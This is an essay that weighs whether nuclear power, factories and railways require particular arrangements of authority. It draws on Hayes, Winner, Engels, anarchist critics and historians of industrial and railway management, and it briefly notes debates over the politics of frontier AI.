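# Do Some Technologies Require a Political Order? Factories, Railways, Nuclear Power and Frontier AI

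## What does it mean to say that a technology requires a political order?

Some writers hold that certain technologies cannot run, or cannot run safely, without a particular arrangement of power among the people who operate them or live around them. Plato thought that a ship at sea needed one captain and an obedient crew, and in 1872 Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, made a similar case about cotton mills and railways. In the 1970s opponents of nuclear power made the idea a public issue by arguing that a society dependent on reactors would lose some of its freedoms. The same reasoning now appears in debates over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

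Denis Hayes, an American environmentalist who had coordinated Earth Day in 1970 and worked at the Worldwatch Institute, a research organisation in Washington, put the nuclear case bluntly in *Rays of Hope* (1977). He wrote that more nuclear plants "must lead society toward authoritarianism", and that a nation relying on reactors as its principal source of energy might be able to run them safely "only in a totalitarian state".

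Hayes's remark about the totalitarian state is limited to safe reliance on nuclear power as the principal source of energy, and he said only that such reliance may require that kind of state. The remark doesn't cover a country that gets a fifth of its electricity from reactors, or one that runs a great many reactors dangerously. Hayes conceded that a nation could attempt widespread nuclear development with precautions no more oppressive than those of his own day. He expected this to end in a nuclear disaster, after which the public itself would demand severe measures. On his account, then, a free society can run reactors for a while, and it loses its freedom only after safety has failed.

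Hayes took his conditions for safety from Hannes Alfvén, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist. Alfvén had written that fission is safe only if critical devices work, key people follow all their instructions, nobody commits sabotage or hijacks a shipment, and no riot, guerrilla war or revolution breaks out near a fuel-processing plant or waste store. Hayes concluded that nuclear power needs guaranteed quiet, everywhere and permanently, and that governments would therefore have to infiltrate dissident groups and deploy a paramilitary nuclear police. But Alfvén's list doesn't include a form of government. To conclude that nuclear power requires a totalitarian state, Hayes also took for granted that such a state could guarantee quiet and that no other kind could.

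He also varied the strength of the claim. At a seminar a year later, in *The Potential for Small-Scale, Decentralized Energy Sources*, Hayes (1978) spoke of dangerous energy sources that would be safe "possibly only in a rather authoritarian society". The abstract in the US Department of Energy's catalogue entry for *Rays of Hope* summarises his argument as the comparative claim that a nuclear-powered world would be more centralised and authoritarian than a solar one. Evidence that refutes the claim about totalitarian states might not refute the comparison.

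### The nuclear fuel cycle in outline

Hayes's argument, like most 1970s arguments about nuclear power, depends on plutonium. An ordinary power reactor runs on uranium. When a neutron hits an atom of uranium-235, the rarer form of the metal, the atom splits and gives off heat and more neutrons, which split further atoms. Most of the fuel is uranium-238, which does not sustain a chain reaction in such a reactor, but some of it absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239, so every commercial reactor of this kind makes plutonium as it runs. When operators remove the used fuel, it still contains the plutonium, mixed with waste so radioactive that a thief could hardly carry it away.

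Reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium and leftover uranium from used fuel, removes that protection. The separated plutonium can go back into a reactor or into a bomb. Hayes put the critical mass of a plutonium-239 sphere inside a beryllium shell at 4 kilograms. A breeder reactor makes more plutonium than it burns by converting uranium-238, so it appealed to planners who expected uranium to run short. In the 1970s debate, "plutonium economy" meant an energy system in which companies separate plutonium from used fuel and then trade, ship and burn it.

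Much of Hayes's alarm came from the quantities of plutonium involved. He told the seminar that a reprocessing plant is basically a chemical factory, and that chemical factories lose track of between a third and two-thirds of a percent of what passes through them. One percent of a ton of plutonium is enough for a bomb, though one percent of a pound is not. He then imagined a world with twice the population, using a third as much energy per person as Americans did, all of it nuclear. It would need 15,000 of the largest reactors, and these and the breeders that supplied them would produce enough plutonium each year for four million Hiroshima-sized bombs. Hayes admitted that the model was crude and unrealistic, but it shows why he thought better locks would not be enough. When the flow of plutonium is large, even a tiny rate of loss adds up to enough for many bombs.

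A country can also run reactors without any of this, by using uranium fuel once and then storing it. Whether the industry had to move on to plutonium was in dispute at the time. A study group that the Ford Foundation sponsored in 1977 found "no compelling reason" to introduce plutonium then, or to expect it before the end of the century, according to *The Wilson Quarterly*'s *Background Books* (1979). An argument about the plutonium economy therefore applies to nuclear power in general only if uranium runs short or governments choose reprocessing for some other reason.

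### Winner's distinctions

The usual framework for sorting claims like Hayes's comes from the American political theorist Langdon Winner. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), Winner quoted Hayes on the first page and asked what it could mean for a technical thing to have political properties. He defined politics as "arrangements of power and authority in human associations", together with the activities within them. This definition is broad enough to cover a foundry or a ship's crew, so a technology can be political in this sense without favouring any type of government.

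Some technologies are political because of how people choose to design them. On Winner's account, the planner Robert Moses had bridges over the Long Island parkways built too low for buses to keep poor and black New Yorkers away from his beaches. Designers have no such latitude with inherently political technologies, which appear to require particular relations of power or to be strongly compatible with them. Winner thought the decisive choice with these technologies was whether to adopt them at all.

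Winner distinguished a strict and a weaker version of the claim that some technologies are inherently political. In the strict version, people must create and maintain certain social conditions for the technology to work, much as a car must have wheels. In the weaker version, the technology is strongly compatible with certain political relationships but does not strictly require them. He also separated conditions internal to a technical system, such as who gives orders in the plant, from external conditions in the society around it. Engels's claim about factories was internal, while Hayes's claim about the totalitarian state is external and, subject to its qualifications, strict.

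The atom bomb is Winner's clearest case of a strict internal requirement, because he argues that such a lethal weapon needs a rigid, centralised chain of command under any regime. Nuclear power is his case of pressure on politics outside the industry, since guarding recycled plutonium could bring background checks, wiretaps and informers into the lives of workers and ordinary citizens. Solar energy illustrates the weaker version of the claim. Its advocates hold that equipment that is small, scattered and easy to understand suits self-governing communities, but they do not claim that it needs democracy.

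It is hard to tell how strictly Winner meant his claim about nuclear power. He granted that in a world of human-made systems nothing is "required" in an absolute sense, yet he thought those who hoped to cure nuclear power's social effects by redesigning reactors and waste systems were "dead wrong". His prediction about how people will reason once the plants exist connects the two statements. He took it partly from Russell Ayres, a legal scholar who had warned in 1975 that real risks of plutonium theft would make infringements of rights seem compelling. Nobody has to curtail liberties when the first reactor opens, but the pressure to do so grows as investment and stocks of plutonium grow. After a certain point, Winner wrote, people who refuse to accept the hard requirements look like dreamers.

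"Required" here means practically, not logically, necessary, and whether something is practically necessary depends on the goal. A ship may need a single captain to survive a storm, but Winner pointed out that the same ship needs only a caretaker when it is docked. In Hayes's case the goal is safety, and how much a society must give up depends on how much risk it will accept.

Winner worried that arguments from practical necessity crowd out every other kind. In societies that depend on large technical systems, he argued, appeals to liberty, justice or equality come to seem idealistic beside the need to keep the systems going. Someone who says that workers have a right to share in decisions is told that this is no way to run a railroad. He suggested that calling a technology inherently political often just means that reasons of practical necessity have eclipsed the others. That reading shifts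 the question from the hardware to what people will accept as a good reason. It also means people can be mistaken, since a society that wrongly believes it needs a strict hierarchy will build the same hierarchy as one that does need it.

Langdon Winner did not claim to settle the matter. He held that some technologies are flexible and others intractable, and that one system can have both sorts of feature. He thought the evidence tended to show that large technical systems are highly compatible with centralised management, but he left open whether they require it, noting counter-examples from Swedish car assembly teams and worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia. He doubted that solar energy was democratic by nature, since its effects would depend on the equipment and on the institutions people built around it.

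### Authority, hierarchy, centralisation and authoritarian government

Many arguments in this field start from the need for somebody to be in charge of a hazard and conclude that a government that voters cannot remove is necessary. Authority is the recognised power of some people to direct others. A hierarchy is an organisation in which higher ranks direct lower ones. In a centralised system, one body makes the decisions for all the parts. An authoritarian government rules without effective elections, courts or civil liberties to limit it. A totalitarian state, in the usual sense, also tries to control social life as a whole.

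Authority does not imply hierarchy, central control or dictatorship. Members of a cooperative may elect a manager, follow her instructions at work and vote her out at the annual meeting. A country may have hundreds of local police forces, each with its own ranks, and no common head. A democracy can run an army from the top down while voters choose the government that commands it. Evidence that a technology needs authority therefore doesn't show that it needs hierarchy, let alone dictatorship, and each of those further claims needs its own argument.

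Plato argued by analogy from the captain's command of a ship to central rule in the state. Winner distinguished a technology's internal organisation from the state's, but used the word "authoritarian" for both. He wrote that the internal social system of the bomb "must be authoritarian" whatever the regime, and that democracies had to stop the habits of nuclear command from spreading into public life. In the terms used here, the bomb needs hierarchy and centralisation, and elected governments have controlled it. Jerry Mander, whom Winner quoted as a proponent of the strict version, said that accepting nuclear plants meant accepting an elite of scientists, industrialists and soldiers. That may be so, but such an elite can be accountable to a parliament.

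Winner did think that authority inside organisations could spread into wider society. He cited a 1976 study of American business leaders who saw the firm's pattern of command as a model for the rest of society, many of them impatient with the principle of one man, one vote. He called such findings far from conclusive, and they concern executives' opinions, not how governments behave.

Authoritarian conduct also occurs inside democracies. Glasius (2018), in *Taking off the blinkers*, defines authoritarian practices as patterns of action designed to sabotage accountability, a definition that can apply to a single agency as well as to a whole state. *Illiberal and Authoritarian Practices in the Digital Sphere* (2018) distinguishes these from illiberal practices, which infringe a person's autonomy and dignity, and uses the US National Security Agency's secret mass collection of data to illustrate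 both. Applied to plutonium, this roughly means that intrusive vetting of reactor staff may be illiberal even under a published law with appeal to a court, while surveillance that an agency hides from courts and legislators is authoritarian even if elections continue. If every nuclear democracy had stayed a democracy, that would be strong evidence against Hayes's totalitarian state, but the smaller harm of authoritarian practices could still have occurred.

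### Winner's essay in 2026

Philosophers have recently returned to Winner's essay, several of them in *Arrangements of Power* (Fox and Cressman, 2026), a collection on his legacy. In its first chapter, *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) argue that scholars have read the essay in isolation from Winner's other work and so have focused too narrowly on the direct effects of single devices. They want to ask how technologies shape the conditions under which any politics takes place. This is a problem for testing Hayes's claim, because if the bomb changed the conditions of political life everywhere, including in countries without one, comparing countries will not reveal the effect.

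The same chapter describes a more practical refinement by Jenny Davis, who extended Winner's work in a 2020 book. She replaces the single idea of requirement with a range. An artefact may demand or refuse an action, or merely request, encourage, discourage or allow it, and may do so differently for different groups. Moses's bridges, for example, allow cars and refuse buses. On this scale, separated plutonium might demand that a plant's operators post armed guards but only encourage a government to watch its citizens.

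*Does Energy Have Politics?* (4TU.Ethics, 2026) places nuclear power beside the bomb as a technology that creates clear political constraints, which is firmer than Winner's wording. Its discussion of coal is more useful. The historian Timothy Mitchell has argued that coal helped to produce mass democracy, because miners, railwaymen and dockers could paralyse an economy and so win the vote, union rights and social insurance. Victor Seow's study of Fushun, a coal city in north-eastern China, counts against a strict reading of that argument. Imperial Japan, the Chinese Nationalists and the Chinese Communists each ran the city's mines in turn, and none of them established a democracy. Workers could also lose their leverage where a government set out to remove it, as when Margaret Thatcher's government defeated the British miners' strike that began in 1984, helped by larger coal stocks and by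 oil and nuclear capacity. This evidence suggests that coal gave workers a chance to gain political power, which they could use in some countries but not in others.

Writers on AI disagree about whether it is inherently political, in Winner's sense, or flexible. Keymolen and van der Haak (2026), in *Artificial Intentions*, call the AI that governments use inherently political, because its need for data, expertise and infrastructure encourages partnerships with private companies. They say it requires horizontal governance, so an inherently political technology need not require command from the top. *How AI Is Political* compares AI to traffic infrastructure rather than atomic energy, and argues that it can strengthen democracy, given the right efforts. Williams (2026), in *On Bullshit Engines' Politics*, also looks for ways in which AI systems could be different. If AI is flexible, people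 can go on arguing about its politics after they adopt it, but if it is as intractable as Winner thought the bomb was, redesigning it later will change little.

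## Was Engels right that factories, railways and ships need authority?

Engels wrote "On Authority" in October 1872, during a struggle over the First International, a federation of workers' and socialist movements. He and Marx held powerful positions on its General Council, and that year's congress at The Hague expelled their rival Mikhail Bakunin, a Russian anarchist. According to *"On Authority" 150 Years Later*, a long anarchist critique, the essay's Italian editor lost the first manuscript when the police arrested him and published a second copy in December 1873. In its four pages, Engels argues against socialists who wanted to abolish authority itself along with capitalism.

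### The argument of "On Authority"

In *On Authority*, Engels defined authority as "the imposition of the will of another upon ours" and added that it presupposes subordination. This definition is broader than the recognised power to direct people, since it covers a robber with a gun, an elected foreman and a majority that outvotes a colleague. Engels then supposed that the revolution had already happened and the workers owned the land and the machines, and asked whether authority would have disappeared or only changed its form. With the capitalists gone, any subordination that remained would have to come from the work.

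Engels's first example is a cotton-spinning mill. The cotton goes through at least six operations, mostly in different rooms, and the mill also needs an engineer for the steam engine, mechanics for repairs and labourers to carry material. Everybody depends on the engine, so the workers must agree on the hours and then all keep to them. Questions about methods or the distribution of material also come up constantly in each room. Engels wrote that these could be settled by a delegate at the head of each branch or, "if possible", by a majority vote. According to a 1914 English translation, *The Principle of Authority*, the workers must settle such questions at once or risk a sudden stop in production. The standard version lacks this reason. Whether a delegate or a majority decides, the individual has to give way, so Engels called the decision authoritarian.

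On a railway, many people must act at exact times to avoid accidents. Engels concluded that a dominant will has to settle all subordinate questions, but that either a single delegate or a committee carrying out the majority's resolutions could represent it. Railway staff also need authority over the passengers. Only the ship needs one person in command, because in danger everyone's life depends on instant and absolute obedience "to the will of one".

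Engels concluded from these cases that the material conditions of production require some authority and subordination under any social system, and that large-scale industry tends to increase both. He called the automatic machinery of a big factory "much more despotic than the small capitalists who employ workers ever have been". He argued that abolishing authority in large-scale industry would mean abolishing the industry itself and returning to the spinning wheel.

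Engels said that all socialists expected the political state to disappear in time, leaving only administrative public functions, so his argument was not a case for a strong state. He did defend the use of rifles and cannon in a revolution, but that argument has nothing to do with machines.

### What is left once the workers can vote

Engels's claim that factories need authority is much weaker if that authority can be a vote. In the mill he describes, the workers could elect every delegate, change the hours at the next meeting and replace the engineer. Each decision would still bind the people who voted against it until the group changed it, so a spinner who would rather start at ten could not do so, however democratic the mill. But this constraint doesn't require an owner, a permanent manager or a hierarchy.

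A few months earlier, in a letter of January 1872 quoted in Anarchist Writers' *Didn't Engels refute anarchism in "On Authority"?*, part of an anarchist reference work, Engels had wondered how his opponents would run a factory, a railway or a ship "without having in the last resort one deciding will, without a single management". A committee that carries out majority resolutions might count as one deciding will, but a mill whose rooms vote on their own questions hardly has a single management. The letter therefore supports a much stronger reading of his claim than the essay does. Lenin later adopted the stronger reading, writing that large-scale machine industry called for thousands to subordinate their will to the will of one, and that this was two or three times as necessary on the railways.

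In *Capital*, Marx had distinguished coordinating a large joint undertaking from supervising its workers. He compared the coordinator to an orchestra conductor, who need not own the players' instruments. He traced supervision to the conflict between those who labour and those who own the means of production. If the workers owned the mill, it would still need coordination, but much of the reason for supervision would be gone. Engels left no room for this distinction when he wrote of the despotism of machinery "independent of all social organisation". Robert Tucker, who translated Engels's essay, remarked that the claim seemed inconsistent with some of what we know of Marx's thinking.

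### The anarchist replies

Bakunin never answered the essay, but anarchists often answer it with a passage he had already written. In *What is Authority*, written in 1870 and published in 1882, he said that he deferred to the cobbler about boots and the engineer about railways. (The passage is familiar as *Bakunin's bootmaker*, from another translation.) But he let no expert impose on him. He consulted several, compared their opinions and kept the right to criticise and check. He thought that people who know different things could direct one another by turns, so that their authority stayed temporary and voluntary. He refused to be governed by a scientific academy even if it issued only correct laws, because people would be obeying what they did not understand and the privilege would corrupt the scientists.

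Part of what goes on in a mill resembles a customer relying on a cobbler's expertise. Spinners can follow the engineer about the boiler because he understands boilers, and ignore him on everything else. The comparison fits a moving train poorly. A customer can compare cobblers and suffers the results of a bad choice himself, but a driver approaching a junction cannot compare signalmen, and other people may die if he trusts his own judgement over the signal. The signal is valuable because every driver obeys the same one, even when one of them knows better.

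Bakunin came closer to this problem in a passage on discipline, quoted by Anarchist Writers, where he accepted that in the midst of a struggle "some direct and others carry out orders", provided that no function stayed attached to one person and those who gave orders could later have to take them. This fits Engels's ship fairly well, since a crew could obey its captain without question in a storm and choose another in port.

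Peter Kropotkin, a later Russian anarchist, discussed the railways in *Free Agreement*, a chapter of *The Conquest of Bread*. Europe then had more than 175,000 miles of line, and a traveller could go from Madrid to St Petersburg without delays and, on an express, without changing carriages. About a hundred companies had arranged this through letters, proposals and congresses. Their delegates went home with a draft contract, which each company could accept or reject. There was no European minister of railways, or even a directing committee. If companies that cared only about dividends could agree this way, Kropotkin saw no reason why railway workers would need a government to do the same.

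This counts against anyone who uses railways to argue for a central state. It doesn't answer Engels's point about running the trains, because Kropotkin's agreements were between companies, and inside each company managers still gave orders. Kropotkin granted that the companies ill-treated their staff and that large ones oppressed small ones, and he blamed capital and state favours for both. Though he didn't offer the companies as a model, he thought they showed that coordination across a continent is possible without a common commander.

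Kropotkin's example of the Dutch canals shows the disagreement more clearly. Boatmen there formed guilds whose members took turns in the order of a register, and anyone who pushed ahead risked expulsion. Engels would have called this authority, because members had to wait their turn or face a penalty, much as workers in his mill example had to start at a set hour. Kropotkin called it free agreement because boatmen chose to join and could leave. He allowed, though, that such a syndicate might tend towards monopoly, and if one did control the traffic, the right to leave would give a boatman little freedom.

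Later anarchists have made this a general objection. Murray Bookchin, an American anarchist, argued that Engels confused "co-ordination" with "command" and "organisation with hierarchy". Anarchist Writers illustrate the distinction with a heavy table that takes four people to move. The table is just as heavy whether the four are slaves carrying out an order or friends who have agreed to move it, but nobody would say that the difference is only one of words. They also argue that Engels's reasoning covers too much. If fixing an hour and keeping to it is subordination, then two friends who arrange to go for a walk have given up their freedom.

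Engels's opponents told him that they would give their delegates a commission, not authority, and he replied that they had only changed the name. *The Problems With On Authority* (2022), by a member of a London anarchist group, explains why the change is more than a new name. Workers cannot veto or remove a manager appointed from above, but they can revise the powers of a specialist whose role they agreed among themselves. Two mills might keep the same hours and give the foreman the same duties, but differ in whether the foreman can dismiss the spinners or be dismissed by them.

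The anarchists are right about that, but a majority decision is not full agreement, since an outvoted spinner has not agreed to the starting hour. The usual answer is that she may leave. Leaving is easy on a group walk, hard when the mill is the only employer in the valley, and impossible for a passenger on a moving train.

Another anarchist objection is that factories depend on workers' own judgment. When workers want to put pressure on an employer without striking, they sometimes follow every instruction to the letter. Output then falls sharply, because production depends on people solving small problems that no manager has foreseen. This is a strong objection to Engels's joke that a sign over the factory gate should order all who enter to leave their autonomy behind. It also weakens Lenin's version of the argument, since obedience alone would not keep a factory running. But workers improvise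 within a schedule, so the objection doesn't show that a mill could run without agreed hours.

### Marglin, Landes and Clark on the rise of the factory

Engels asked what authority the mill's machinery needed, but not whether owners had chosen machinery, or the factory itself, because it gave them authority. The economist Stephen Marglin raised that question in "What Do Bosses Do?" (1974). Berg (1988), in *Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up*, set out Marglin's case and the economic historian David Landes's 1986 reply, and weighed both against the history of the English textile trades.

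Before factories, much European manufacturing ran on the putting-out system, in which merchants supplied material to people who spun or wove it at home. It was cheap, but the workers decided when and how hard they worked, and some kept some of the material. Marglin argued that owners gathered workers into factories to solve these problems. In his view the key to the factory's success was "the substitution of capitalists' for workers' control of the production process", and better machines had little to do with it. He pointed out that jenny spinning, handloom weaving and filemaking used similar techniques in cottages and in factories.

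His argument depends on separating profit from technical efficiency. A method is technically more efficient if it yields more output from the same inputs. Suppose a weaver works 45 hours a week at home and makes nine pieces of cloth, while in a factory she works 60 hours and makes twelve. Each piece still takes five hours, so the factory is no more efficient. But the owner makes more money if he can get the extra hours without raising her pay in proportion. If mills arose this way, their discipline reflects what owners wanted, and Engels was wrong to attribute it to steam power.

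The economist Paul Samuelson had already asked why, if the capitalist adds nothing, workers don't set up for themselves and undersell him. Credit may be part of the answer. Berg notes that outworkers who were free in principle to sell elsewhere were often in debt to one master.

Landes conceded that owners wanted control, but they had wanted it for a long time. He argued that factories succeeded only when power-driven machinery arrived, because without it they could not beat the low costs of work at home. What made the British factory succeed, he wrote, was "not the wish, but the muscle". Some early mills relied on forced labour, but Landes maintained that without it they would have paid what free workers asked and still made money, because the new carding and spinning machines were so much better than hand work. Oliver Williamson offered a further explanation, that a factory under one management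 saved on transport and stocks and controlled quality better.

Berg thought that Marglin had paid too little attention to machines, which nineteenth-century workers regarded as the greater threat to their control. But her evidence also undermines the idea that machines made factories necessary. The water frame, a spinning machine that Richard Arkwright patented in 1769, is the standard example of a technology that belonged in mills. Yet a small, hand-turned replica in London's Science Museum spins very well. R. L. Hills, a historian whom Berg quotes, believed that cottagers could have used the machine at home, and that Arkwright's partnership prevented this because people would have copied it in private, making the patent worthless. The partners licensed it only in units of a thousand spindles, which made economic sense only in a water-powered mill. The courts did not overturn the patent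 until 1785, and by then nobody was thinking of a smaller version.

The spinning jenny, a hand-worked machine with several spindles, suited households or factories depending on its size. It spread through Lancashire cottages with 12 to 16 spindles and only later grew into factory versions with a hundred or more. Berg concluded that the relative efficiency of home work, workshops and factories depended on the local supply of labour, credit and market power, and that almost any combination was possible. She also warned against romanticising the alternatives to factories. Sheffield's independent craftsmen, for example, were almost entirely under the control of a few merchants.

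The economic historian Gregory Clark asked in *Factory Discipline* (1994) whether discipline triumphed because new technologies required tight coordination or because it got more effort out of workers than they would freely give. He found that it succeeded mainly by increasing effort, which is closer to Marglin's view than to Engels's. But Clark thought that the workers benefited too. He argued that they lacked the self-control to earn more on their own, and so in effect hired capitalists to make them work harder.

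The second half of Clark's conclusion is harder to accept than the first. In a teaching chapter also titled *Factory Discipline*, Clark (2003) writes that before the factory many workers had worked when they liked, and talked and drunk beer on the job, and that much popular opposition to the Industrial Revolution came from dislike of the new regime. People do sometimes resent a discipline they have chosen, but many factory workers were children. One overseer in a nineteenth-century Birmingham press shop told an official inquiry that girls who started at nine were less nimble than those who started at seven, and these girls had not hired anyone to discipline them.

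If Clark is right about effort, much of the authority in real cotton mills was overseer's work, in Marx's sense. Engels's point about hours still holds for a mill that runs many machines from one engine. But the evidence on the water frame suggests that running machines this way was partly a business decision, and that a society that had organised spinning differently would have needed fewer shared working hours.

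### Railways under command and under the workers

The railway is a harder case for the anarchists, because two trains cannot use the same track at once, and that limit does not come from a licensing decision. Russia tried Lenin's interpretation of the need for authority. In September 1920 Leon Trotsky put railway workers under the "militarisation of labour", and according to the historian Jonathan Aves, the network collapsed disastrously that winter. The historian William Rosenberg found that centralised administration left the railways unable to respond properly to local circumstances, and that people protected themselves by saying they had no instructions. Anarchist Writers present this as a refutation of Engels, but the collapse cannot be blamed on the orders alone, because the country was coming out of a civil war. Rosenberg's observation is better evidence, because it describes how strict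 obedience interfered with daily work.

After the Spanish Civil War began in 1936, workers in Barcelona took over the trams and railways and ran them through their unions. This is evidence against the claim that such systems need a private owner. It does not show whether the arrangement would have lasted, because the workers inherited track, vehicles and skills from the old companies and ran the systems only briefly, during a war. Spanish anarchists did not claim to have done away with direction. Buenaventura Durruti, who led one of their militias, rejected classic military rules but still told his military adviser that "discipline, co-ordination, and planning are indispensable".

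Durruti's remark is close to the compromise Engels had offered. Engels wrote that "we could understand each other" if the anti-authoritarians had said only that a future society would restrict authority to what the conditions of production make inevitable. He was right that some authority is inevitable in this limited sense. Many people working on one connected process need common rules that bind even the unwilling, and when delay would be fatal they need someone whose orders they follow at once. This is a strict requirement in Winner's sense, but a limited one, which an elected committee can meet on most days. The stronger claim, that such work needs a single permanent management whoever owns the machines, doesn't follow from any of his three examples. Even his example of a captain's absolute command concerns times of danger. How much permanent hierarchy a system needs depends on how often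 such danger arises and how much time there is to consult. Engels offered no evidence on either point for railways, where managers in the United States were already building elaborate hierarchies.

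## Did accidents force the early railways to adopt managerial hierarchy?

Engels asserted that a railway needs a dominant will but gave no historical evidence. The American business historian Alfred Chandler later supplied a history that seems to support Engels. In *The Visible Hand* (1977), Chandler argued that salaried managers took over from markets much of the work of coordinating the American economy, and that the railways led the way. He defined a modern business enterprise as one with many distinct operating units run by a hierarchy of salaried managers.

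In Chandler's account, the owners of canals and turnpikes mostly let other people run the boats and coaches on them, and the first railways, which used horses, often did the same. When steam locomotives replaced the horses, a single headquarters had to control operations "if only to prevent accidents", he wrote in *The railroads* (1995), a reprinted chapter of the book. He thought this especially true of the United States, where nearly all railways relied on a single line of track.

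### Two trains on one track

A hypothetical single-track line runs sixty miles between Ashby and Barton. A siding at Milton, the halfway point, lets one train stand aside while another passes. All trains travel at twenty miles an hour. One leaves each end at 9:00, both reach Milton at 10:30, and both leave at 10:40.

One morning the Ashby train has engine trouble and leaves at 10:00. The Barton train reaches Milton on time, and nobody there knows where the Ashby train is. If the Barton driver keeps to the timetable and leaves at 10:40, the trains will meet at 11:05, about eight miles past Milton. Neither driver has been careless, but the timetable is safe only while both trains are punctual, and nobody has the authority or the information to change it.

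The railway could order the Barton train to wait until the Ashby train arrives. That prevents the collision, but if the Ashby engine is beyond repair, the Barton train and every train behind it will wait all day. Under a better rule, the Barton train waits only until 11:30, and an Ashby train that cannot reach Milton by then must stay at Ashby. A crew that breaks down on the way sends a man ahead with a flag. This works without a dispatcher if everyone knows the rule and all the watches agree. But if the Ashby engine fails completely, the Barton train loses fifty minutes for nothing. A dispatcher with a telegraph line to both stations could have sent it on at 10:40.

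A single track strictly requires only a binding rule about which train goes first. A dispatcher with the power to change the orders improves on that rule, and becomes more useful as the number of trains grows. If a railway has dispatchers, only one can control each stretch of track, because two who each release a train could cause a collision.

### From the Western Railroad to the Erie

Chandler's main example is the Western Railroad in Massachusetts. After a head-on collision there in 1841, an inquiry led to new lines of responsibility. George Whistler, the chief engineer, set them out in a "Report on Avoiding Collisions and Governing the Employees". He split the line into divisions and introduced a system of regular reports. According to *Imperial Origins of the Large Corporation* (2025), a critical history of these methods, Chandler called the result the first modern, carefully defined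 internal structure in an American business. The railway did well under this structure. In 1846 the president of a South Carolina line counted the Western among the best-managed railways in the country and used its costs as a benchmark for his own line's.

In the 1850s Daniel McCallum, a self-taught engineer and bridge builder, took the idea further as superintendent of the New York and Erie Railroad. He explained in his annual report that the superintendent of a fifty-mile line could be out on it constantly and know every employee, so even an imperfect system might succeed. On a five-hundred-mile line, he argued, the same system would fail. McCallum divided the Erie into six geographical divisions. He wanted each official to have defined responsibilities, enough power to carry them out, and a duty to report "all derelictions of duty" promptly. The head of operations was to receive "a complete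 daily history of details in all their minutiae".

McCallum and Henshaw's *New York and Erie Railroad diagram representing a plan of organization* (1855) shows the number and class of employees in each department. Slate's *The First Modern Organizational Chart Is a Thing of Beauty* (2014) reports the historian Caitlin Rosenthal's view that the chart was partly a response to the telegraph. Telegraphed news of trouble down the line could prevent wrecks, but the volume of new information also made a complex system more confusing, and McCallum needed to bring it under control.

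McCallum's reasoning differs from the argument about accidents. He thought one attentive superintendent could manage a fifty-mile line, even though trains can collide on it, but not a longer line with more people than he could know. Chandler's earlier article *The Railroads* (1965) shows how much larger railways were than steamboat lines. The largest steamboat line on the western rivers had six boats and would rarely have cost more than $175,000 a year to run, while the Pennsylvania Railroad's transportation department paid over a million dollars in wages alone in 1854. Steamboat explosions and fires killed many passengers, yet most steamboat lines were cooperative arrangements among separate owners, so danger alone did not produce a managerial hierarchy on the rivers.

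### Telegraphs, timetables and signals

Many railway managers resisted the telegraph, which is surprising if safety depended on using it for central command. Schwantes's *Iron Horses Versus Lightning Wires* disputes Chandler's claim that railway and telegraph "marched across the continent in unison", and finds that this resistance lasted until decades after the Civil War, even on the Erie and the Pennsylvania. Railways could therefore operate for a long time without the telegraph, though more of their passengers may have died without it.

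The Union army's railways tried both methods during the Civil War. McCallum, by then in charge of them, believed in supervising and altering train movements by telegraph. Herman Haupt, who had organised the Pennsylvania's operations before the war, scoffed at this. According to Schwantes's *At War With Time and Space*, Haupt ran his trains from the field on strict timetables. In the Ashby example, Haupt would have relied on the standing rule and McCallum on the dispatcher. The case shows that the same trains could run under quite different degrees of central control over daily movements. It is not evidence that railways can do without hierarchy, because both men held command in an army.

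Central dispatching also created a new risk, because a crew that trusted its orders completely would follow a wrong one too. In September 1907 the Quebec express hit a northbound freight train head-on near Canaan, New Hampshire, and rescuers took twenty-five dead and dying from a single coach. According to the newspaper account in US Deadly Events' *freight and passenger trains collide in dense fog near West Canaan, NH*, the cause was a mistake in the dispatcher's orders. The freight conductor had understood from a night operator that he had plenty of time to reach a siding.

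Block signalling, which English railways developed, takes much of this work away from the dispatcher. The company divides the line into blocks, and no train may enter a block until the train ahead has left it. Each signalman needs to know only whether the next block is clear, which his neighbour can tell him. In later automatic systems the train itself sets the signals. On single lines, British companies gave each section one wooden or metal staff, and only a driver carrying it could enter. Two trains therefore could not meet, and no superior had to decide anything at the time.

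Drivers must still obey the signals, so the authority Engels described remains, though it now lies with signalmen of equal rank or in the equipment. Even with block signals, two trains may stop safely in neighbouring blocks, facing each other, with neither able to move. A person or a rule must still determine which goes first.

A second track removes even that problem for trains running in opposite directions. But tracks and signals cost money, and English companies adopted the block system only when heavy traffic made it necessary. By then, 270 regular trains a day passed some points on a single company's network. American railways had longer distances and less traffic, so they built single track and relied on timetables, orders and the crew's alertness. Part of the hierarchy that Chandler describes was therefore a cheaper alternative to equipment.

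### Officers and owners

Chandler's order of events may also be wrong. In *Knowing More as Knowing Less?*, the accounting historians Hoskin and Macve (2000) concluded from company archives that Whistler introduced the Western's new structure in 1839, from the railway's first day of operation. If so, the 1841 collision cannot have caused it, although Whistler may well have foreseen that trains would collide.

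Hoskin and Macve trace the structure to the US Military Academy at West Point, which trained both Whistler and Haupt. From 1817 its superintendent, Sylvanus Thayer, made cadets write constantly, examined what they wrote and graded every part of their performance. Hoskin and Macve argue that graduates took these practices into business and used them to measure and control people. On their reading, even Chandler thought the new methods were more sophisticated than coordination or economic survival required.

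*Imperial Origins of the Large Corporation* traces the railways' managerial hierarchy to the army as a whole. By the time merchants began planning railways, the army already had regional divisions, specialised departments and a printed manual full of standard forms. In 1828 the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad adopted rules for its engineers that an army officer had modelled on the army's regulations and in places copied from them. The company was then moving from planning to construction, so these rules governed surveyors and builders before it had any trains that could collide. Three army engineers, including Whistler, wrote the Western's 1840 rule book.

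This is good evidence about where the methods came from, but weaker evidence about why companies kept them. Directors who feared accidents could have adopted an army model because it was ready to use. The West Point link is also disputed. Hoskin and Macve report that two of their critics, Trevor Boyns and John Richard Edwards, accept it for the federal armory at Springfield but not for certain railways. McCallum, who had no known military background before the war, arrived at very similar principles.

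The army comparison still weakens the claim that railways specifically needed hierarchy. The army had thousands of people and a great deal of property spread across a continent, but no trains. H. S. Haines, a railway manager, said in 1890 that a properly organised railway, with its staff, field and line officers, "is an army". If the same structure suited both, the number of people and the distances involved explain it better than trains do.

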